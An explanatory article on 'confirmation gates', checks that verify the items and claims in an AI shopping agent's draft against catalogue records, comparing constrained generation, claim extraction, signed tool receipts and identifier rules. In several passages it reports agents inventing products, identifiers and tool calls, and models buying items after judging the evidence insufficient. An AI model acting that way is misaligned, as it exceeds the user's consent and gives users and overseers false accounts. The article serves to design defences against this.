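# Confirmation gates: checking the items an AI agent introduces before the user sees them

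## What a confirmation gate is and what it checks

A confirmation gate is a separate check on an AI agent's draft before the user reads it. It suits agents that answer questions about a known set of items, such as the products in a shop, the films on a streaming service, or the packages in a software registry. When a draft mentions an item for the first time, the gate determines whether that item can be shown as written, needs changing, or must be withheld.

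An agent here is a language model that works in steps, calls tools such as a catalogue search, and writes replies to a user. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) counts a system as fully an agent if it can choose what to do next, such as searching again, asking the user a question or stopping. A program that always searches once and then writes up the results does not qualify. The catalogue is the authoritative list of items the service can offer, with a record for each. In a shoe shop, a record might hold a title, brand, sizes, price, stock count and material.

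Older recommendation software ranked entries from a fixed list, so it could not offer an item that didn't exist. A language model writes free text and can produce a title that matches no real item, as Wang, Cui and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). They distinguish this fault from a second one, in which the item exists but the model gets its facts wrong, often because the item is newer than the model's training data. Engineers try to prevent both faults by grounding, which means tying what the agent writes to retrieved catalogue records. Grounding lowers the risk, but an agent given the right records can still write something that differs from them.

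### From request to reply

Suppose a shopper asks an outdoor shop's agent for waterproof walking boots under £120, delivered by Friday. The agent turns the request into a search, reads the records it returns, perhaps searches again, and drafts a reply naming four pairs. Without a gate, the draft would go straight to the shopper.

With a gate, a program first picks out the new items and the claims in the draft. An item is new if neither the shopper nor an earlier checked reply has named it. A claim is one checkable statement about an item, such as its price, stock or material, so "Waterproof, and only £110" contains two claims. A checker then gives a verdict on each new item and claim. The checker may be a fixed rule, a program, another model or a person, and many systems use more than one. The reply goes out only after these checks, with failed items removed or corrected.

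The Indian online retailer Flipkart has run a system built in roughly this order. It takes vague searches such as "best smartphones" from the site's logs and sends the people who made them two or three recommendations by WhatsApp (Kulkarni, A. and Shah, 2026, *Bridging Search and CRM*). One agent reads reviews on the open web and collects candidate phones. Another looks up each name in Flipkart's own search, takes the first listing that is in stock and deliverable to the customer's postcode, and notes its product ID. It also replaces the specifications gathered from the web with those in the catalogue. The match is sometimes wrong because the first deliverable listing is a different phone.

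The gate, which Flipkart calls the Review Agent, runs next. It fetches the record for each product ID and checks every specification in the draft against it. It looks up the launch date again on the web. It also compares the phone with the budget, category and features in the original search, and drops any phone that fails any of these checks. The whole pipeline makes about eight model calls per search, takes 15 to 20 seconds and costs two or three US cents. The wait is acceptable to Flipkart because the messages go out the next day, but a shopper in a live chat would notice it.

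### Four pairs of boots

The Review Agent checks each item for legitimacy and relevance. An item is legitimate if it exists in the catalogue, the draft describes it truthfully, and its listing deserves trust. It is relevant if it fits what the user asked for, including stated limits such as a budget. Trust is checked separately because a listing can exist in the catalogue and still mislead. For example, *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) includes a test case in which a new seller without ratings offers a deep discount and gives no reason for it.

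British consumer law is relevant to both. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, says a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee. Answers about prices and products must be accurate, and a deal-comparison agent's results should match the customer's search criteria. Breaches can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

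The four pairs in the shopper's draft each need something different from the gate.

Pair A is real, costs £110, and fits. Its record supports everything the agent wrote about it. It should pass unchanged, but it still has to go through every check because nothing in the draft shows that it is the good one.

Pair B is also real and also fits, but the shop lists it under another title. The agent may have used the maker's short name, while the catalogue has a longer one with a model number and a colour. A checker that searches for the exact words will find nothing and reject B. The result for B depends on the matcher, the part of the checker that decides whether a name refers to a catalogue entry.

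The agent invented pair C. The name sounds right and the brand may well exist, but the catalogue has no such boot. C therefore fails the existence check, and there is no record to check its price or material against. C also shows why the matcher can't ignore every difference in wording. If it did, it would match C to the nearest real boot, and the reply would show the invented name with the real boot's price.

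Pair D exists, so it passes the check that stops C. But it costs £135, and nothing in its record supports the agent's claim that it is waterproof. The price bears on relevance, and comparing two numbers is enough to catch the problem. The waterproof claim is harder to check. It bears on legitimacy because it describes the boot, and on relevance because being waterproof is one of the shopper's conditions. D may be waterproof even if its record doesn't mention it, so the accurate verdict on the claim is "unsupported" rather than "false".

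| Pair | In the catalogue? | Claims supported? | Fits the request? | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| B | Yes, under another title | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| C | No | No record to compare | No record to compare | Hold back |
| D | Yes | "Waterproof" unsupported | No: £135, and waterproofing unknown | Not as written |

Information like this is missing often enough that a gate needs a verdict for it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The rate page listed a nightly price, including a mandatory charge, but had no information about tax. Even after reading the entire page, an agent could not tell whether the stay was within budget. Whether the boots can arrive by Friday is similarly hard to check, because it depends on the shopper's address and the time of day as well as on the boot.

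The gate can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets a bad item such as C reach the shopper, while a false rejection stops a good one such as B. Shoppers tend to discover false acceptances when they click a link and find no boot. The harm from a false rejection is easy to overlook because nothing in the reply shows that a pair is missing.

Published results often cover only one of the two errors a gate can make, which are passing bad items and stopping good ones. Flipkart's staff checked 2,218 recommendations by hand and found the specifications fully correct in 99.1% of them and the launch date correct in 99.2%. Those figures are good, but they cover only what passed the gate. They don't show how many sound phones the Review Agent dropped, or how accurate the drafts would have been without it. The catch rate, the share of bad items that a gate stops, also leaves out good items stopped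 by mistake, so a gate that stopped everything would score 100%.

*The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a gate that guards a store of answers drawn from documents. The gate blocked all ten deliberately corrupted answers and admitted all six sound ones. The paper concludes only that the gate works at its current setting, which is appropriate for such a small test. A gate that wrongly rejected a third of all good answers would still admit all six about one time in eleven.

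Small error rates also add up over a reply. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo give the chance that at least one false message survives as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ), where each p is the chance that one message is still false after all checking. The same formula works for items. If each of four boots has a 5% chance of being a bad item that the checks missed, the reply has a 19% chance of containing at least one. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the same paper describes agents repeating one another's mistakes, so the true figure could be noticeably different.

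### Saying and doing

Passing the gate allows the agent to mention pair A, but not to buy it. Shimizu and colleagues order an agent's possible actions from recommending an item to shortlisting it, adding it to the cart, going to checkout and paying. They draw the line at the cart, the first step where the agent acts inside the transaction instead of advising on it. Before that step, the question is whether a statement is true and useful. From that step on, it also matters whether the user consents and whether a wrong purchase can be returned.

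Their experiment suggests that an agent won't reliably act on its own judgment of the evidence. They gave sixteen models shopping tasks in which the user had delegated the purchase, and asked each model to report, along with its chosen action, whether the product information settled the user's main concern. Models bought the product even when they had reported that this information was missing. The prompt encouraged them to buy, since it said that a recommendation alone would leave the task unfinished. Even so, a correct judgment of the evidence doesn't by itself stop the purchase, so another part of the system has to enforce that judgment.

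The Agent Payments Protocol, a Google standard, uses signed mandates to prove what a buyer authorised, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the steps of a checkout. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that neither covers whether the product matches its description. The shopper could sign a valid mandate for pair D believing that it keeps water out. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) therefore gives a shop separate checks for the text an agent generates, the state of the checkout, and the authority of the buyer and the payment.

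Many products let a person approve or reject an AI agent's action before it happens. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, according to AWS, a developer can have the agent pause before it runs a particular function, so that the application can show the user the function's name and values and ask for a yes or no. *Confirmation Gates*, a glossary page from Macha, which sells AI agents for customer service, uses that term for a similar pause before the agent sends a reply or issues a refund, but not before it runs a search.

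"Confirmation gate" is a descriptive name with no settled meaning. Researchers use various other words for checks on what an agent writes. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* uses "verifier", and Flipkart uses "Review Agent". Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo describe "moderator" agents that block or edit other agents' output, and warn that a moderator built on a language model is prone to the same failures as the agents it oversees. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses "guards". One of these guards rewrites unsupported product claims as uncertain ones, so for pair D it would tell the shopper that the listing doesn't confirm waterproofing.

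### When an old item needs checking again

The gate runs the full check only on new items. If the shopper likes pair A and asks whether it comes in brown, the gate already has A's catalogue entry from the first round and needs to test only the new claim about colour. Repeating the full check would take time and money, and each repeat could reject a good boot by mistake. The gate still checks new claims about items that are exempt from the full check. For example, a shopper may ask about a boot that doesn't exist, and the agent may describe it favourably. The boot is exempt because the shopper brought it up, but the agent's claims about it are new and no record supports them.

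A verdict can also go out of date. A boot's material seldom changes, but its price and stock can change within the hour. *MACS* (Huang, Beygi and colleagues, 2026), a shopping system for a single merchant's catalogue, lets stored data expire after 30 seconds to 30 minutes, depending on how fresh it has to be, and checks stock again when the shopper adds an item to the cart.

The shopper's limits can also change. If the budget drops to £100, pair A is too expensive, even though the boots haven't changed. If it rises to £140, pair D is no longer too expensive, but the doubt about waterproofing remains. MACS keeps each limit until the user revises it, so a new ceiling replaces the old one, and a remark such as "actually HP is fine" lifts an earlier ban on the brand.

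Agents handle such changes badly on their own. Yang and colleagues ran shopping conversations with simulated customers and had a model score them from 0 to 2. Scores for keeping track of what the customer had said averaged 0.23 in sessions that the customer abandoned and 0.98 in the rest, while scores for asking clarifying questions hardly differed. Their own agent has three guards, one of which blocks any recommendation based on a rejected option or an outdated limit. When they removed all three at once, the share of successful sessions fell from 0.82 to 0.68. Another of the guards only limits repeated searches, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from outdated items.

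Sfiris has a more exact way to decide when a verdict has lapsed. Each approval includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the data behind it, and the system compares that data with the current state before anyone acts on the approval. If anything differs, the approval is void and a new decision is needed. Sfiris scripted seven changes, including a new price, lost stock, an outdated delivery promise and missing evidence for a claim, and all seven approvals lapsed as intended. With the comparison switched off, an outdated approval went through. These synthetic cases show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often a real shop's data would trigger it. For pair A, the fingerprint would have to cover the boot's price, its stock, the Friday delivery and the shopper's £120.

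## Restricting the agent to the catalogue or checking what it writes

A shop can deal with invented items either by restricting the agent to names in the catalogue or by letting it write freely and checking the names afterwards. Restriction would have prevented pair C, the invented boot, but not pair D, the real boot that costs £135 and may not be waterproof.

### Choosing from a list

The simplest restriction is a candidate list. A search pulls perhaps fifty boots from the catalogue, a program numbers them and puts them in the prompt, and the model answers with the numbers of the boots it picks. The program then prints their titles from the catalogue records.

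A model asked to stay on the list may still occasionally stray from it. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RPTune*, had a small Google model pick products from catalogues placed in its prompt, and 0.83% of its picks during training were not valid products. Some hosted models can prevent this. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* feature guarantees that a reply follows a format the developer supplies, and the format can restrict a field to a fixed set of values. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, cite 2024 documentation that limits the set to 1,000 values for OpenAI and about 120 for Google's Gemini. A shortlist fits within these limits, but most catalogues are too long.

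A shortlist can also leave out the right item. Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, using recorded conversations in which one person recommends films to another. They searched a catalogue of 6,924 films to build a shortlist of 250 for each conversation. On average, the shortlist included only 28.8% of the films that the person receiving recommendations had accepted.

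Each model's ten suggestions received a score from 0 to 1, with more credit for accepted films near the top. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.150 when it chose from the shortlist and 0.293 when it wrote titles from memory. These scores are not directly comparable, because a good film outside the shortlist could earn credit only when the model wrote from memory. But with all 6,924 titles in the prompt, the model scored 0.264, which suggests that most of the loss came from limiting the choice to a shortlist. A shortlist built from other viewers' tastes held 48.6% of the accepted films and raised the score to 0.228. A film missing from the shortlist never reaches the user, just like a film that a gate wrongly rejects, and a gate can't recover it because the agent never drafts it.

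Small shops may not need a shortlist. Hu and colleagues found that 92.9% of 56 online shops had catalogues of under a million tokens, the words and word fragments a language model reads and writes. Current models can take in that much at once. On deliberately hard requests to seven of these shops, Gemini 3.7 Flash picked the reference product 36.8% of the time with the whole catalogue in its prompt, compared with 27.8% for the best system that searched first.

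### Constrained generation, step by step

Constrained generation applies the restriction while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one token. Constrained generation rules out some tokens before the program picks.

Suppose that the outdoor shop sells three boots from an imaginary brand: Fellmark Ridge Mid, Fellmark Ridge Low and Fellmark Tarn.

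1. Before any conversation, a program arranges all the catalogue's titles in a prefix tree, in which titles that begin the same way share a branch. The three boots share "Fellmark", and two of them also share "Ridge".
2. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a start marker, a special token that it has learned to put before an item.
3. The program now tracks the model's position in the tree. After "Fellmark", only "Ridge" and "Tarn" continue a real title, so it sets the probability of every other token to zero. It scales up the remaining two so that they add up to one.
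4. The end marker becomes available only when the model has written a complete title.
5. After the end marker, the model can use its whole vocabulary again.

If p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, the new probability in step 3 is p(t)/Z for an allowed token and zero for any other, where Z is the sum of p over the allowed tokens. Suppose that after "Fellmark" the model gives "Summit" 0.7, "Ridge" 0.2 and "Tarn" 0.1. There is no Fellmark Summit, so "Ridge" rises to two thirds and "Tarn" to one third. The reply will name a real boot, but not the one the model was most likely to name. Without the constraint, a gate could have caught the invented name and revealed that the agent had no suitable boot to suggest, but constrained generation removes that warning.

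The model can also pick badly among real items. Suppose it puts 60% of its probability on one brand, split evenly among ten boots, but the shop stocks only one of them. It puts the other 40% on a second brand, split among four boots that are all in stock. The program allows both brand names, so the model picks the first brand 60% of the time and must then complete the title of that brand's one available boot. If the model had weighed only the boots in stock, it would have picked the first brand 13% of the time (0.06 out of 0.46). Wu, Yang and colleagues prove in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (2025) that this kind of error affects even a model that knows exactly how relevant every possible item is. The error disappears if the model trains on the same catalogue it later chooses from.

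Many systems use beam search, which keeps several partly written titles and drops the least likely ones at each step. This helps, but *Beyond Fixed Depths and Widths* (2026) points out that after an early wrong choice, the right item may be missing from all the remaining titles. Wu and colleagues show that beam search can get the first recommendation right and still miss many of the other good ones, which matters for a reply that lists four boots.

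Item codes are a variant of the same idea. Each item gets a short sequence of symbols, learned so that similar items have codes that begin alike. The model writes the code instead of the title, and a program looks up the item. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's system, which uses codes of eight symbols. For one feed, Su and colleagues built the tree from about 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days, and every recommendation met that limit. The restriction added 0.033 milliseconds per step. They argue that filtering afterwards would be wasteful, since the filter might discard every video the model produced. In a live test, adding this recommender to the feed raised views of videos less than a week old by 5.1%, but the test did not compare restriction with filtering.

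### Three methods on one model

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, compare three ways of keeping a model to the catalogue, under the name RecLM. All three use the same model, Llama 3 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) to write a start marker before each item. They differ in what happens next:

- **Retrieval:** a program converts the model's internal state at the marker into a point on a map of all the items, and inserts the title of the nearest one.
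- **Titles:** the model writes a title under the constraint described above.
- **Codes:** the model writes a code of four symbols under the same kind of constraint.

The tests used catalogues of 11,726 games, 34,452 films and 49,985 toys, with 10,000 users for each. The model received a user's earlier choices and listed ten items. A hit means the list included the user's actual next choice.

| Method | Hits: games | Hits: films | Hits: toys | Items outside the catalogue (games, films, toys) |
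|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 6.0% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Titles | 8.7% | 14.7% | 6.6% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Codes | 7.3% | 17.0% | 7.1% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fine-tuned, no constraint | 7.3% | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.8%, 17.5%, 35.9% |
| Title constraint, no fine-tuning | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.6%, 11.9%, 4.2% |

The title method includes improvements besides the constraint. When Liao and colleagues added only the constraint to the fine-tuned model, items outside the catalogue fell to zero. The hit rate rose slightly for games and films, and from 4.0% to 5.8% for toys.

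The last row of the table shows how the guarantee can fail. The constraint starts only when the model writes the start marker, so nothing restricts an item named without one. A model that has only been told to write markers often omits them. In a separate test that called for ten items, the model without fine-tuning wrote exactly ten markers in 40% to 72% of its replies, while the fine-tuned models did so almost every time.

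Fine-tuning also made the models worse at other tasks. The original model solved 64% of a set of programming problems, while the title versions solved 58% to 60% and the code versions 51% to 53%. On school mathematics, the original scored 78% and the retrieval version trained on toys scored 34%. Such losses are tolerable in a video feed, but may not be in an agent that has to plan searches and hold a conversation. The constraint itself slowed writing by only 5% to 8%, and building a tree of a million titles took 30 seconds.

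### What restriction leaves unchecked

All these methods guarantee membership, meaning that the item has an entry in the catalogue, but the title shown to the user may not be the item's real title. For the title method, Liao and colleagues had another model rewrite the catalogue's titles to be shorter and clearer. The film *Batman vs. Robin* became "Batman vs. The Court of Owls". The new title leads to a real record, so it counts as a valid item, but a user who searched for it would find no film of that name. A service can avoid this by showing the original title from the record.

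An item can also be in the catalogue without being relevant to the request. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a bride wants a smudge-proof lip colour for a tiny bag, ideally under 10 grams. The nearest match weighed 15 grams, but the model sometimes chose 23-gram products and described them as close to what she wanted.

Even when an item is in the catalogue, the text around it can be false. The model writes freely after the end marker, so it could name pair D correctly and then call it waterproof when it isn't.

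Stock and price raise a different problem because they can change after a prefix tree is built. Su and colleagues note that a tree can leave out items that are out of stock, but a shop would have to update the tree as fast as its stock changes. Otherwise, the agent could still name a boot that sold out since the last update. The items that can arrive by Friday also differ between shoppers, so one tree can't cover that requirement for everyone.

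### What restriction costs

Constrained generation needs access to the model's probabilities at every step. A shop has this access if it runs its own model, but one that rents a model over the internet can usually use only the short lists of allowed values described above. Xu and Bouyarmane's method handles 100,000 values with 67 milliseconds of preparation, but someone has to install it where the model runs.

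New items are also a problem, because a model will rarely choose an item it has never seen, even though adding the title to the tree takes moments. Su and colleagues held back the newest 2% of products in a beauty catalogue during training, then tested the model on users whose next choice was one of them. The unrestricted model never ranked the right product first. When they restricted it to the new products alone, it did so only 4.3% of the time. A shop therefore has to retrain the model now and then, and if it uses item codes, it must also assign one to each new product. *SIA* (2026), a paper on shopping search, says that generating item identifiers is seriously difficult with billions of listings that change often.

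The third drawback is that restriction limits the model's use of outside knowledge. The model can still use what it learned in training to choose among real titles, but it can't name a boot from a review and then check whether the shop has it. This matters for requests such as "best phones for gaming", where the useful evidence is in reviews.

### Writing first and mapping afterwards

An early system called BIGRec took the opposite approach, letting the model write titles that could not be recommended and then replacing them with real ones. *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (2023) gives "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)" as an example of such a title. BIGRec turns the model's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures the distance to every item in the catalogue, and recommends the nearest, as *Distillation Matters* (2024) explains.

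BIGRec keeps invented items from reaching the user, but it is not a gate, because it always finds a nearest catalogue item and so never rejects a suggestion. It would replace pair C with a real boot, however poor the match. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, BIGRec named no items outside the catalogue, but its hit rates were lower than those of all three RecLM methods on every dataset, at 4.0% for games, 8.6% for films and 4.1% for toys.

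Flipkart's phone recommender also writes its recommendations before mapping them to the catalogue, and then adds a confirmation gate. Its first agent reads the customer's search and stops if the customer is looking for a particular phone, since there is nothing to research. For a broader search, a second agent rewrites the query in several ways, searches the web with each version, and collects phones that appear repeatedly in independent sources. It writes a reason for recommending each phone and keeps links to the reviews.

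The next agent matches each phone to a Flipkart listing, sometimes the wrong one, and a pricing service supplies the price for that customer's account, including discounts. The Review Agent then checks specifications and launch dates in parallel to save time. Kulkarni and colleagues also rely on it to remove wrong matches, but they don't report how many there were or how many it caught.

Wrong matches may be hard for this gate to detect. Before the Review Agent runs, the previous agent takes the name, price and specifications from the listing it found. If that listing is for the wrong phone, these details still agree with each other and with the record. The remaining clues are the launch date and the reasons drawn from reviews of the intended phone. The staff who checked specifications by hand compared them with Flipkart's own product details, so a wrong match could have passed their check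 too.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran an ablation, a test in which researchers change one part of a system to see what difference it makes. They changed how the agents were coordinated. In one version a central agent called the others as needed, and in the other they ran in a fixed order. The researchers measured how often messages broke content rules, such as giving the launch date only if the customer had asked for something recent. Messages broke these rules 8.5% of the time with the central agent and 35.4% of the time with the fixed order. Both versions included the gate, the Review Agent, so the test can't show what it contributes. It does show that messages can pass a final reviewer and still break rules that are not among the reviewer's main checks.

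The business result doesn't show the gate's effect either. Click-through was about 285% higher than in Flipkart's earlier WhatsApp campaigns for phones. But the new campaign went to well-off customers who had just searched for a phone and clicked on nothing, and it gave them personal recommendations with reasons. Many recipients also forwarded the messages, and the click count includes clicks from the people they sent them to, so 15,061 messages produced 37,258 visits. The share of recipients who opened the message, which forwarding can't inflate, rose by only about 8%. To measure the gate's effect, Flipkart would have to split one set of drafts, send only part of it through the Review Agent, and count the errors and the good phones lost in each group.

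### Choosing and combining

For a small shop that rents its model, the best starting point is probably to put the whole catalogue in the prompt and have the model answer with item numbers. A larger shop can do the same with search results, provided it measures how often the search misses good items. Constrained generation with titles or codes suits a company that runs its own model and makes very many similar recommendations, as YouTube does. Letting the model write first and checking its items afterward makes most sense when the request depends on knowledge from outside the catalogue and the user can wait for the checks.

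Many systems will want both restriction and checking, because they catch different faults. *Rationale-Augmented Retrieval with Constrained LLM Re-Ranking for Task Discovery* (2025) describes a system that gives an untuned model a filtered candidate list, then checks that its output has exactly the required form. The outdoor shop could go further by having its agent choose boots by number from the search results and having a program fill in each title, price and stock status from the live record. The agent could then no longer invent a boot or get its price wrong in that part of the reply, and the gate could focus on sentences such as "these will keep your feet dry".

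The gate would still need to check for names in the sentences the agent writes about its choices. An agent that picks pair A by number might add that the pair is "lighter than the Fellmark Summit", even if no such boot exists. Restricting the numbered choices would not prevent this.

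## Picking out the new items and claims in a draft reply

A gate can't check a paragraph as it stands. It needs a list of the new items, the claims about each one, and the catalogue record or tool result that should support each claim. Suppose the outdoor shop's agent has written this draft, with letters in place of the boots' names:

> Pair A is waterproof and £10 under your budget. Pair B is lighter, and pairs C and D will both keep your feet dry. All four can arrive by Friday. I like the look of D best.

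1. The gate finds every item named, including any that the agent mentions only in passing. Here there are four.
2. It sets aside items that aren't new, but keeps any new claims about them. Here all four items are new.
3. It splits the sentences into single claims and fills in what they leave out. "£10 under your budget" becomes "pair A costs £110", and "all four" becomes four claims. The remark about D's looks is an opinion, so it drops out.
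4. It attaches the evidence that each claim relies on.

| Item | Claim | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Waterproof | A's record |
| A | Costs £110 | A's record |
| B | Lighter than A | The weights in both records |
| C | Waterproof | None, because C has no record |
| D | Waterproof | D's record, which doesn't mention it |
| A, B, C, D | Arrives by Friday | A delivery lookup for each, impossible for C |

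Each new item also needs an existence check, even if the draft makes no claim about it.

A gate can get the list of new items and claims by having a model extract it from the finished prose, or by having the agent submit it with the prose. It can also require every item to have an identifier copied from a tool result.

### Extracting claims with a model

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which extracts claims from an answer one sentence at a time, using neighbouring sentences for context. A model first removes anything that nobody could verify. It then looks for ambiguities, such as an unclear "it", and resolves them if readers would probably agree on the meaning. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims that make sense on their own.

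If Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity, it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid checking something the writer never meant. In a gate, though, a dropped sentence would reach the shopper unchecked, so the gate should send it back to the agent to rewrite.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running each with GPT-4o. Claimify's claims followed from the original text 99.0% of the time and covered 87.6% of the checkable information. VeriScore's claims followed from the text just as often but covered only 56.1%. DnD's covered 92.2%, but about one in nine didn't follow from the text.

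Newer models still miss many claims in harder material. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) compares models with human annotators at identifying the promises companies make when they go public. Depending on the category, GPT-6 Luna found 45% to 80% of the claims, and Gemma 4 31B found 58% to 92%. Statements about boots are usually plainer than corporate promises, so a shop's model might do better, but the shop would have to measure this.

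*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a technical support system whose extraction prompt excludes greetings, opinions, questions and hedged language, because otherwise the model extracts statements that nobody can check. A shop should apply these exclusions to claims but not to item names. "The Fellmark Summit might suit you" is hedged, but it still names a boot that doesn't exist.

An extractor can also correct a mistake by accident. If the agent wrote that pair A costs £100 and the extractor wrote down the correct price, £110, the claim would pass and the shopper would still see £100. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by instructing the model to copy claims exactly, even implausible ones. It also limits the list to ten claims per answer, which would be too few for four boots with three claims each.

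Sorting claims by type makes it easier to attach evidence to them. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) have a model label each claim in a shopping conversation as an action, a number or an attribute. A program compares actions with the log of tool calls, and numbers with prices, stock and the cart. Only attributes, such as "waterproof", go to a second model, along with the product's catalogue record. The paper uses these checks to score agents after a conversation has ended, but a gate could sort claims the same way before the reply goes out.

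### Having the agent declare its claims

VerityGate, a checker that Gupta (2026) describes in *VERITYGATE*, avoids extraction by making the model declare what it relies on. In Gupta's tests, an optimiser chooses up to three credit cards for a household and a language model explains the choice. The model writes the explanation as a series of claims with six fields each: an ID, a claim type, the text for the user, and lists of the evidence records, names and numbers behind that text. A program then makes four checks:

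- **Evidence:** every record cited exists in the optimiser's output.
- **Names:** every declared name is on a list of allowed names.
- **Numbers:** every declared number exactly matches one in the optimiser's output, apart from 0 to 3, which are always allowed.
- **Claim type:** the claim cites the kind of record its type requires. A comparison of two cards, for example, must cite a record of which card wins in a spending category.

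The user sees only the claims that pass all four. The checks themselves take about nine millionths of a second for 14 claims.

The program reads the declared lists but not the text, so it doesn't check any name or number that the model leaves off them. Gupta acknowledges this gap and gives an example of a claim that mentioned "general purchases", which was not an allowed name. The model had declared no names, and the claim passed, though three human raters all said it should have failed. Similarly, the boot agent could declare only pair A and then write that it is "lighter than the Fellmark Summit".

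Another weakness of the design is that it only requires a declared number to appear somewhere in the optimiser's output, not necessarily next to the declared name. A shop that copied these checks could approve a claim that gives pair D the price of pair A.

VerityGate also rejects some correct claims. In a sample of 25 claims, the raters unanimously accepted four that the program had rejected, mainly because the model had written a number as 2400.0 where the list had 2400.00. Before any corrections, 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed at least one check. After the models got one chance to fix their errors, Sonnet's failure rate fell only to 45.7%, and all 841 of its remaining failures were violations of the claim-type rule. A true claim can break that rule by citing the wrong record, so these figures don't show how often the models said something false.

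Agents' citations are often incomplete in other settings too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) finds that many claims in agents' answers are supported by a search result that the answer cites elsewhere or doesn't cite at all. A gate should therefore check everything the agent retrieved about an item before failing a claim about it as unsupported.

*TRACER* (2026) uses a more demanding format. For each sentence, an agent records which tool call the sentence relies on, the exact source text, and how the sentence relates to that text, for example as a quotation. A program can easily test whether the source text appears in that call's output. For pair D, the agent would have to find text stating that the boot is waterproof, but the record contains no such text.

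### Tool receipts

An agent can also cite a tool call that never happened. NABAOS, which Basu (2026) presents in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, prevents this with receipts. The software that runs the tools writes a receipt for every call, recording the tool's name, the number of results, key facts such as prices, and the time. It signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one.

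The model then tags each claim in its reply with a receipt and a type of source, such as direct tool output, inference or a lack of results. A program looks up the receipt and compares it with the claim. The claim "We have no vegan boots in your size" passes only if the cited search returned nothing.

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 scenarios in four languages. Two thirds contained a deliberate error, such as a changed price or an invented source, and the rest had none.

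| Method | Errors caught | Clean replies flagged | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0% | 0% | None |
| Ask the model twice and flag differences | 45% | 12% | 3–5 seconds |
| Compare each claim's meaning with the tool output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 seconds |
| Search for suspicious text patterns | 35% | 8% | 2 milliseconds |
| Small trained classifier | 68% | 10% | 50 milliseconds |
| NABAOS | 91% | 4% | 12 milliseconds |

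NABAOS was best at catching invented tool calls (94.2%) and worst at catching invented sources (78.4%). The test had equal numbers of all six error types, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, but that average is 87% and the overall figure is 91%. The deliberate errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" contradicts a field in the receipt, while a slightly misleading paraphrase may not contradict any field.

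The model has to write the tags itself. Claude models did so about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. NABAOS treats every claim in an untagged reply as unsupported, so a gate that held back all unsupported claims would block about 8% to 15% of replies for lacking tags, even if they were accurate. One remedy is to require a set format. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), several agents can finish a task only by submitting a structured report, and a program sends back rejected reports with reasons.

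### Copying identifiers from tool results

A genuine receipt for an empty search can still mislead if the agent searched for the wrong thing. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) gives the example of a factory manager who asks an agent about defects at one workstation. The agent makes up a plausible identifier, the database returns no rows, and the agent reports that quality there is excellent. In a test of 72 tool calls in which the model could enter any text as an identifier, it invented 43% of the identifiers.

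*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes an in-car assistant that may copy identifiers but never invent them. Before any tool call runs, a program collects the identifiers in it and looks for each one in earlier tool results. The assistant can start navigation to a place with the code "loc_lux_222378" only if a previous result contained that code. Otherwise, the program blocks the call and returns the draft to the agent for revision. A related check compares the reply with the log of actions, so the assistant can't say it has closed the windows if it hasn't.

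In the outdoor shop, the same rule would require each boot in a reply to carry a product ID from an earlier search. The agent has no ID for the invented pair C, so C fails. Pair B passes because its ID leads to its record, whatever name the agent used. This is the rule's main advantage over extraction, which would have to match B's name. But the agent could attach a real boot's ID to C's name, so here too the program should take the title from the record. The rule doesn't catch the unsupported claim about pair D, because D's ID is genuine.

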